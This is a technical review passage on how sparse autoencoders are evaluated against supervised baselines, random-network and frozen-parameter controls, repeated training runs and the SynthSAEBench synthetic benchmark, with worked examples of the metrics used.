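SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so an SAE design can rank first and still be less useful than a method that doesn't use an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with such methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its public SAEs.

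Kantamneni and colleagues build SAE probes by selecting the 16 or 128 latents that differ most between the two classes and training a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, which include ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks, use the original activations. The researchers imagine a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They test whether this person gets better results when SAE probes are among the options.

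With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, since a few meaningful latents should leave less room for overfitting. They tested training sets as small as two examples, class splits as unequal as 95 to 5, and labels with up to half flipped at random. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

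They also did worse than logistic regression on many tasks when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

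A weak comparison could have produced the opposite conclusion. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let SAE probes use every token but kept the baselines on the last one, the figure rose to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to use every token too.

Kantamneni and Engels also tested SAEs that Karvonen and Rager had trained for SAEBench. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. But probing is also a proxy. They acknowledge in the paper that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage over the full activation, so these results don't show that SAEs found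 the wrong features.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). They had hoped that a probe on a few SAE latents would pick up fewer accidental patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

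### AxBench and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from existing descriptions of SAE latents. The supervised methods could use 144 training examples for each concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that expressed the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model. A language model rated the steered answers separately from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that ignores the concept scores 0 overall.

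| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

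Difference in means, one of the simplest supervised methods, beat SAEs at both tasks. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

The two SAE rows show that much of the detection problem came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often had a suitable latent under another description. But a classifier that only counted the words in each text reached 0.914 without access to the model, which makes 0.917 less impressive. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Linear probes had nearly the best detection in the table but the worst steering. RAVEL had similarly found that a continent was easier to read than to control.

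Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches after filtering. On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting. Removing a filter that favoured latents with a strong effect on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag well tended to steer well.

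However, AxBench starts with a concept and looks for a latent, while Jørgensen and Hansen search for latents that match some tag and drop the rest. Their concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen show that an SAE contains some latents that are good for steering, but it may not contain one for the particular concept someone wants.

### Known and unknown concepts

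SAEs look better when compared with other methods that learn without labels. Single SAE latents clearly beat single entries of the residual stream at SAEBench's probing tasks, and were easier to describe than neurons or PCA components. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues also found that SAE latents separated labelled concepts better than the models' own neurons. Partially suppressing latents to remove a concept also allowed more precise control than partially suppressing neurons.

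This fits the main reply to the negative results. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) distinguishes tasks where the researcher supplies the concept from tasks where the researcher is trying to find it. Probing and steering are tasks of the first kind, and researchers can use labelled examples to train a method for exactly the concept they need. An SAE might be more useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what is biasing a model, or to a medical researcher looking for unexpected predictors of a disease. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* similarly treats the loss of interest in SAEs as an overcorrection, because their purpose is to discover the concepts a model uses.

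Kantamneni and colleagues made two small discoveries of this kind. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was also active on many sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, and many of those sentences were in fact ungrammatical. A latent for punctuation led them to notice that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, which a classifier could use to tell the two apart without learning anything about style.

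The researchers later used logistic regression to find both problems too, so an SAE was not necessary. But they found them with the SAE first, and they concede that it has a practical advantage because public descriptions of its latents already exist. An SAE can also split a classifier's decision into several reasons, whereas a single probe gives only one direction. To measure how well a method discovers concepts, a benchmark would have to hide concepts its designers know about and count how many the method finds.

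## Random dictionaries, random networks and repeated training as controls

A probing accuracy of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing what an SAE would score if it had not found the model's features. Researchers can estimate that score with a control: they prevent an SAE from learning in some respect, then run the same tests on it. If the control scores as well as a trained SAE, the score is not evidence that the trained SAE found features. Makelov and colleagues (2024) ran a control of this kind on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used such controls for SAEs trained on general text, with tests like those in SAEBench.

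### Frozen decoders and encoders

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text, using the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries have 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They trained three controls on the same data in the same order:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
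- The frozen encoder keeps the random directions that determine what each latent responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above.

The paper's summary reports that the controls match trained SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different controls. The frozen decoder produced the probing result, and the soft-frozen decoder produced the other two. No single control did well on everything, as the averages of three runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma show:

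| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the frozen decoder in this table so that they vary in the same way as real activations, so the decoder is not completely random. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell to 0.43, but the scores for probing (0.67) and RAVEL (0.56) hardly changed.

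The pattern is easier to understand given which half of the SAE each test uses. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder affects them only indirectly, and the encoder trained with it still sees 500 million tokens. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for these tests, and it did worse on both. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretation score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

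Still, 0.64 is well above the 0.50 that guessing would give. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. A high probing score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is good. The soft-frozen SAE also had latents that could be described clearly even though their directions had stayed close to random ones, so a good description doesn't show that a latent's direction is meaningful.

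RAVEL also uses the decoder, because the edited latents must be turned back into an activation. The fully frozen decoder did much worse on RAVEL. At an L0 of 160 or more, it scored between 0.57 and 0.62 in single runs, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE, and its average over three runs was 0.55. Doing nothing scores about 0.5, so random directions achieved between a quarter and a half of the trained SAE's gain. The trained mask helps because it can select a combination of random directions that moves the activation the right way.

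At the other two locations, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, so little can be concluded from the controls' similar scores. One control on Llama-3-8B failed to train. It explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with controls in 30 combinations of location, SAE design and type of control. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on single-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL. Of the ten exceptions on RAVEL, six involve the soft-frozen decoder and four involve JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.51. With three runs of each SAE, the statistical test could easily miss a real difference.

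### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The claim that controls match trained SAEs on RAVEL therefore depends on the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this decoder can represent the model's features only by chance. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions.

That calculation concerns an exact match, but a latent can also move part of the way towards a feature. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent may move to

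d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with r, which the constraint allows, and 0.6 with f. By chance, the closest of the 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.1 with f. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a noisy version of any feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. They take the small decline as a sign that the test is insensitive to learning. But the score falls much further, to 0.56, when the directions are fixed completely, even though a limit of 0.95 already allows a similarity of only 0.31 with a feature. The results fit at least as well with a small learned component producing most of the gain over fixed directions.

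Their observations of ordinary training suggest the same. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE had already reached an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training and chose the soft-frozen control's limit of 0.8 partly because of it. The control therefore resembles a partly trained SAE more than one that has learned nothing.

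The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the summary's. RAVEL can distinguish learned directions from fixed random ones, at least at the one location where it worked, but it doesn't show whether the learned directions are accurate. The paper's synthetic experiment, where the true directions are known, tests accuracy directly. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the same three controls, repeat the runs, and report the gap on each metric separately.

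### SAEs on random networks

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In some versions, they replaced all the trained weights, or all except the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another version used the weights from before training. They also ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation.

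Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE by automated interpretation, but asked the language model about marked tokens instead of whole passages. In the largest model, the latents from random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network, while the noise version scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower.

An SAE can still find structure in a random network, because the network turns the same token into a similar vector each time. Suppose the network's input is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds the strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths along different directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random non-linear layers can also make vectors look sparser, but they didn't establish which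 effect explains the results for language models.

Many latents from the random networks detected a single word, which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random ones it stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The SAE may have described the random network correctly, but the interpretation score doesn't show whether a latent reflects anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

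*SAEBench* includes a similar comparison for Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained network generally scored significantly higher than those on the random one, except on targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy, so Karvonen and Rager warn against comparing TPP scores between models.

The two studies are compatible. Several of SAEBench's tests concern concepts such as a person's profession, which a detector of single words captures poorly. SAEs trained on random chess and Othello networks also recovered little of the board. But a low score on a random network may only mean that the network doesn't contain the information. This control can show that a test depends on what the language model has learned, but not that the SAE has divided that knowledge into the right features.

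### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can also train an SAE twice and compare the results. If there is one correct dictionary and training finds it, both runs should find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

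Runs shared 42% of their latents for an SAE with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% for one with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then compared nine runs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run probably misses some interpretable latents. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

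Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure, and propose the pairwise mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the highest total of |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)| over all one-to-one pairings

Here n is the number of latents, and aᵢ and a′ⱼ are decoder directions from the two runs. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 on language-model activations. This is an average similarity, while the 30% is the share of latents above a threshold, so the two figures are compatible. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, PW-MCC would be 0.80, but at most half the latents would count as shared.

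To check whether agreement between runs indicates correctness, Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. For both designs, agreement between runs followed the same trend as recovery and ended at a similar value. But the SAEs had the right number of latents, and the TopK SAEs also had the right sparsity, while nobody knows the right values for a language model.

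### Why agreement doesn't establish truth

Two training runs can agree because they share the same error. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty favours a "dog" latent that stays inactive on golden retrievers, and it does so in every run. PCA is an extreme case because it always produces the same directions from the same data, yet it scored below the no-change baseline on the original RAVEL.

The most repeatable SAEs aren't necessarily the best. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty had more latents in common across training runs than TopK SAEs did, but in SAEBench the ReLU SAEs, which use such a penalty, had the most absorption. SAEs can also have similar latents because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers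 match latents between neighbouring layers.

Disagreement between training runs doesn't show that their latents are wrong. Suppose a model has a million equally common features, and each run's dictionary has room for 100,000 latents and fills it with a random selection of these features. Two runs will share about 10,000 latents, or 10% of each dictionary.

Training runs that disagree on individual latents can still share structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs and matched the true directions poorly. The runs found much the same region but divided it up differently.

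Gerasimov and colleagues then trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, differing only in their starting values. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing these unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As in the synthetic data, the unstable latents lay in a region that was similar from run to run. About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

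Repeated training is still informative about individual latents. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across training runs fell sharply, although automated interpretation could still give high scores. Comparing runs therefore revealed a difference between the trained and random networks that the automated descriptions did not.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this comparison. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and probing results were close to the reference after only 5 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, only 2% of its latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore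 get similar scores with largely different latents, so a score can't show that either has the correct ones.

### Whether one correct dictionary exists

None of these comparisons shows whether a single correct dictionary exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

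"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a smaller SAE's dictionary was complete by adding latents from a larger SAE. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. To test whether latents are atomic, the paper trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

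A larger SAE might combine concepts because this lets it use fewer latents at a time. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe every coloured shape using two at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, although it contains no new information. Making the dictionary larger can therefore make it more complete and less atomic.

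The meta-SAE result is harder to interpret than the completeness result. The Einstein direction may be close to "scientist" because the two concepts often occur together, even if the model treats Einstein as a unit of its own. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, similarly advises researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition.

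Mathematics can guarantee a unique answer under strong assumptions. Song and colleagues adapt an older theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly with at most k active latents. If different sparse combinations always produce different activations, and the data cover enough combinations, any two such dictionaries are the same except for the order and scaling of their directions. With n latents, the theorem needs

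k × C(n, k)²

examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is more than 10³⁶⁰. Fewer might be enough in practice, but real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly either.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most developed case for a single dictionary. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of the model's M features, and that the features' directions differ enough to recover their strengths. They prove that no comparable dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than K active latents, and that any dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K for some activations.

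The theorem also requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary freely, so it may not rule out the "blue square" dictionary, which uses one latent where the original uses two. A single direction can represent both blue and square only if the ratio between their strengths is fixed. The dispute therefore depends partly on how features occur in real text, where many combinations never appear.

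Peng and colleagues also derive predictions that don't require knowing the true features. An SAE too small to hold every feature should learn the most common ones first, so its latents should also appear in larger SAEs. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

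These results are evidence against the view that larger SAEs only split concepts into smaller pieces. They are weaker evidence that the directions that persist across SAE sizes are the true features, because an error that the training objective rewards could also persist. Results for embedding models also may not apply to the residual stream of a model that generates text.

Even within this theory, the directions aren't always unique. When one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", Peng and colleagues point out that the same activation can be written in several ways. Let p and q be the strengths of "dog" and "golden retriever", and let w₁ and w₂ be their directions. For any positive number λ,

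pw₁ + qw₂ = (p + λq)w₁ + q(w₂ − λw₁)

Both versions use two latents, and each latent is active on the same inputs in both. Only the direction for "golden retriever" differs. A score that compares directions would be lower for one version, while a score based on when latents are active would be the same for both.

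## Synthetic activations with realistic structure

Synthetic activations have a correct dictionary, and in 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge compared SAEs with one that had 512 features. Most papers on new SAE designs have since included a synthetic test, but it is usually small and built for that paper alone, which makes results hard to compare across papers. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench as a larger, common test, and they revised it that July. They made its features overlap, tend to occur together and imply one another because earlier work suggested that these properties make real activations difficult for SAEs.

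### How the benchmark builds one activation

Each feature has a fixed direction of length 1 and a target rate, the share of samples in which it should be active. For example, the features might include "dog" (10% of samples), "golden retriever" and "poodle" (2% each) and "outdoors" (20%). These numbers are invented, but the steps are those the benchmark uses.

1. Draw a number for every feature from a standard normal distribution. The draws are weakly correlated, because 25 shared random numbers influence all of them. Suppose they are 1.5 for "dog", 0.9 for "golden retriever", 1.1 for "poodle" and 0.3 for "outdoors".
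2. Compare each draw with a threshold that gives the right rate. A standard normal number exceeds 1.28 in 10% of cases and 0.84 in 20%, so "dog" passes and "outdoors" does not. The threshold for each breed is 0.71, and both pass.
3. Give each feature that passed a strength. This is a random number around the feature's own average, with negative values set to zero. Suppose "dog" gets 6, "golden retriever" 4.5 and "poodle" 4.
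4. Remove any feature whose parent is inactive. "Dog" is active, so both breeds remain.
5. If several mutually exclusive siblings remain, keep one at random. Suppose it is "golden retriever".
6. Multiply the child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's average. If "dog" averages 5, "golden retriever" becomes 4.5 × 6/5 = 5.4.
7. Multiply each direction by its strength and add them up, with a constant offset b:

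a = 6 d_dog + 5.4 d_retriever + b

The breeds have a low threshold because later steps often remove them. A breed can be active only when "dog" is, so it has to pass the threshold in 20% of samples to end up active in 2%. Raising the 20% to 24% roughly makes up for the samples in which the breed is removed in favor of its sibling.

In the standard setting, 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. The most common are active in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees. Each parent in a tree has four mutually exclusive children, and the lowest level is three steps below the root. The other features have no parent or children.

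The feature directions are close to random. The cosine similarity between a feature and its most similar neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The overlap is roughly proportional to √(ln N / D), where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions reduces it far more than removing features does.

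They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training an SAE of this size on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

### Measuring recovery

The main score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It works like the comparison of two training runs by Song and colleagues, but with the true directions in place of the second run. If the SAE has L latents with directions wⱼ, and the N true directions are dᵢ, then

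MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × the highest total of |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)| over all one-to-one pairings

Take three features A, B and C at right angles, and three latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarities are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The best of the six possible pairings matches latent 1 with A, latent 2 with B and latent 3 with C. The total is 1 + 0.28 + 0.8 = 2.08, so MCC is 2.08/3, or 0.69. The more lenient MMCS from 2022 would be 0.80, because latent 3 can count for both B and C.

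Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the closest match to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Latents 1 and 2 are both closest to A, so uniqueness here is 2/3.

F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction, and averages the scores over all latents. Two copies of the same good detector would both score well, so uniqueness is a useful check on F1. None of these scores penalises a 4,096-latent SAE for the 12,288 features it has too few latents to represent.

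### Results for five designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages over five runs at an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features are active at once:

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
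| L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best but reconstructed the activations worse than every design except L1. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them best but was worst at detecting the features. Results varied so little between runs that gaps of 0.01 are usually meaningful, which is rarely true of benchmarks on language models.

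The ranking depends partly on L0. At an L0 of 20, F1 rises to about 0.82 for JumpReLU and BatchTopK and falls to 0.86 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the improvement at the lower L0 to absorption. Allowing more active latents generally raised recall and lowered precision. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which uses both MCC and F1 to check SAEBench, found that MCC often stays high at L0 values where F1 has already fallen.

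For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout can detect these features almost perfectly despite the overlap. Part of the probes' lead over SAE latents may come from calibration, since each probe had its own threshold tuned on labelled data, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

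### How Matching Pursuit overfits

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well without finding the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by keeping the 16,384 features and reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. Explained variance fell for the other designs as superposition increased, but it rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

Suppose a Matching Pursuit SAE has already subtracted every feature it has learned, and the remainder is unrelated to its dictionary. Some of its 4,096 directions will still resemble the remainder by chance. In 1,536 dimensions, the closest direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the remainder, and subtracting its contribution would remove less than 1% of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the similarity would be about 0.23 and the reduction about 5%. Wrong latents therefore improve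 reconstruction more when directions overlap more. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents from the activation in one pass, so it can't select a latent to fit the remainder left by the others.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible encoders can easily overfit, which may explain why simple ones are hard to beat. Later results support a weaker version of this claim. In a follow-up, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin ran Anthropic's model Claude in a loop to raise the benchmark scores. Claude adapted a 2010 algorithm that uses the reconstruction error to correct the encoder's initial estimate. A single correction step worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. Together with several other changes, the single step raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised probes, and MCC from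 0.78 to 0.84.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder. Instead, it solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation to find a few latents that reconstruct it well, with a penalty for using similar directions together. This method recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings tested, so a flexible way of choosing latents doesn't have to overfit. However, the features in these settings were all independent of one another, so the tests left out the hierarchies and mutual exclusions in SynthSAEBench.

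Choi and colleagues also measured how much an ordinary encoder loses. They took a trained ReLU SAE whose directions were nearly correct, kept its decoder, and recomputed the latents separately for each activation. This raised the correlation between learned and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98, but it hardly helped when the SAE had learned poor directions.

### Feature hedging

Claude's best SAE was active at nearly the right times, but its directions had an average similarity of only 0.84 with the true ones. One reason is that an SAE with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing features, an effect that Chanin and colleagues named feature hedging in 2025.

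Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a latent for "dog" but none for "golden retriever", and the two features have orthogonal directions. Both features have strength 1 when active, and half of all dogs are golden retrievers. If the latent points exactly along "dog", the squared error is 0 for other dogs and 1 for golden retrievers, or 0.5 on average. If the latent also includes half of the "golden retriever" direction, the squared error is 0.25 for every dog, which halves the average error without increasing the number of active latents.

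The mixed latent is still active for every dog and nothing else, so its F1 is 1, but its cosine similarity to the true "dog" direction is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Hedging can distort a latent's direction without making it a worse detector, which would matter most for steering. It comes from having too few latents in total, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to use few latents at once.

Chanin estimated how much this limits MCC by training a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true strengths of the features, as if the encoder were perfect. MCC reached only about 0.87, so an SAE of the recommended size probably can't get much closer to 1 while minimising squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this part of the problem new designs should solve, since they expect real SAEs to be too narrow as well.

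### A test that most SAEs failed

Korznikov and colleagues, who also trained the SAEs with frozen random parts, ran a simpler synthetic test with much worse results. Their data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features activated independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. In one version every feature was active in 0.625% of samples, and in the other the rates ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the average number active.

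With equal rates, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3 with a similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. With varied rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

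Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 latents on every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions than a limit on the average number. They did not test this explanation directly.

### Why the rankings differ

Matryoshka SAEs came first in SynthSAEBench but failed in Korznikov and colleagues' study. The two studies' scores are not equivalent, because Korznikov and colleagues count close matches among all the true features, while SynthSAEBench's MCC averages the similarity of matched pairs. By the first method, even a perfect SAE with 4,096 latents would recover only a quarter of SynthSAEBench's features. But finding only 3 of 3,200 features, as in Korznikov and colleagues' study, is a failure on any measure, so differences in the data must also contribute to the conflicting results.

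Interference is much stronger in the smaller space. Suppose an SAE has the correct directions and reads each feature with a dot product. When 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. With over 3,000 inactive features, dozens will have higher readings than a typical active one, so keeping the 20 largest readings would keep more wrong features than right ones. In SynthSAEBench, the same calculation gives √(34/768), or 0.21 of a typical feature's strength, and an inactive feature almost never has as high a reading as a typical active one. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, so TopK's 99.9% doesn't show that its latents were active on the right inputs.

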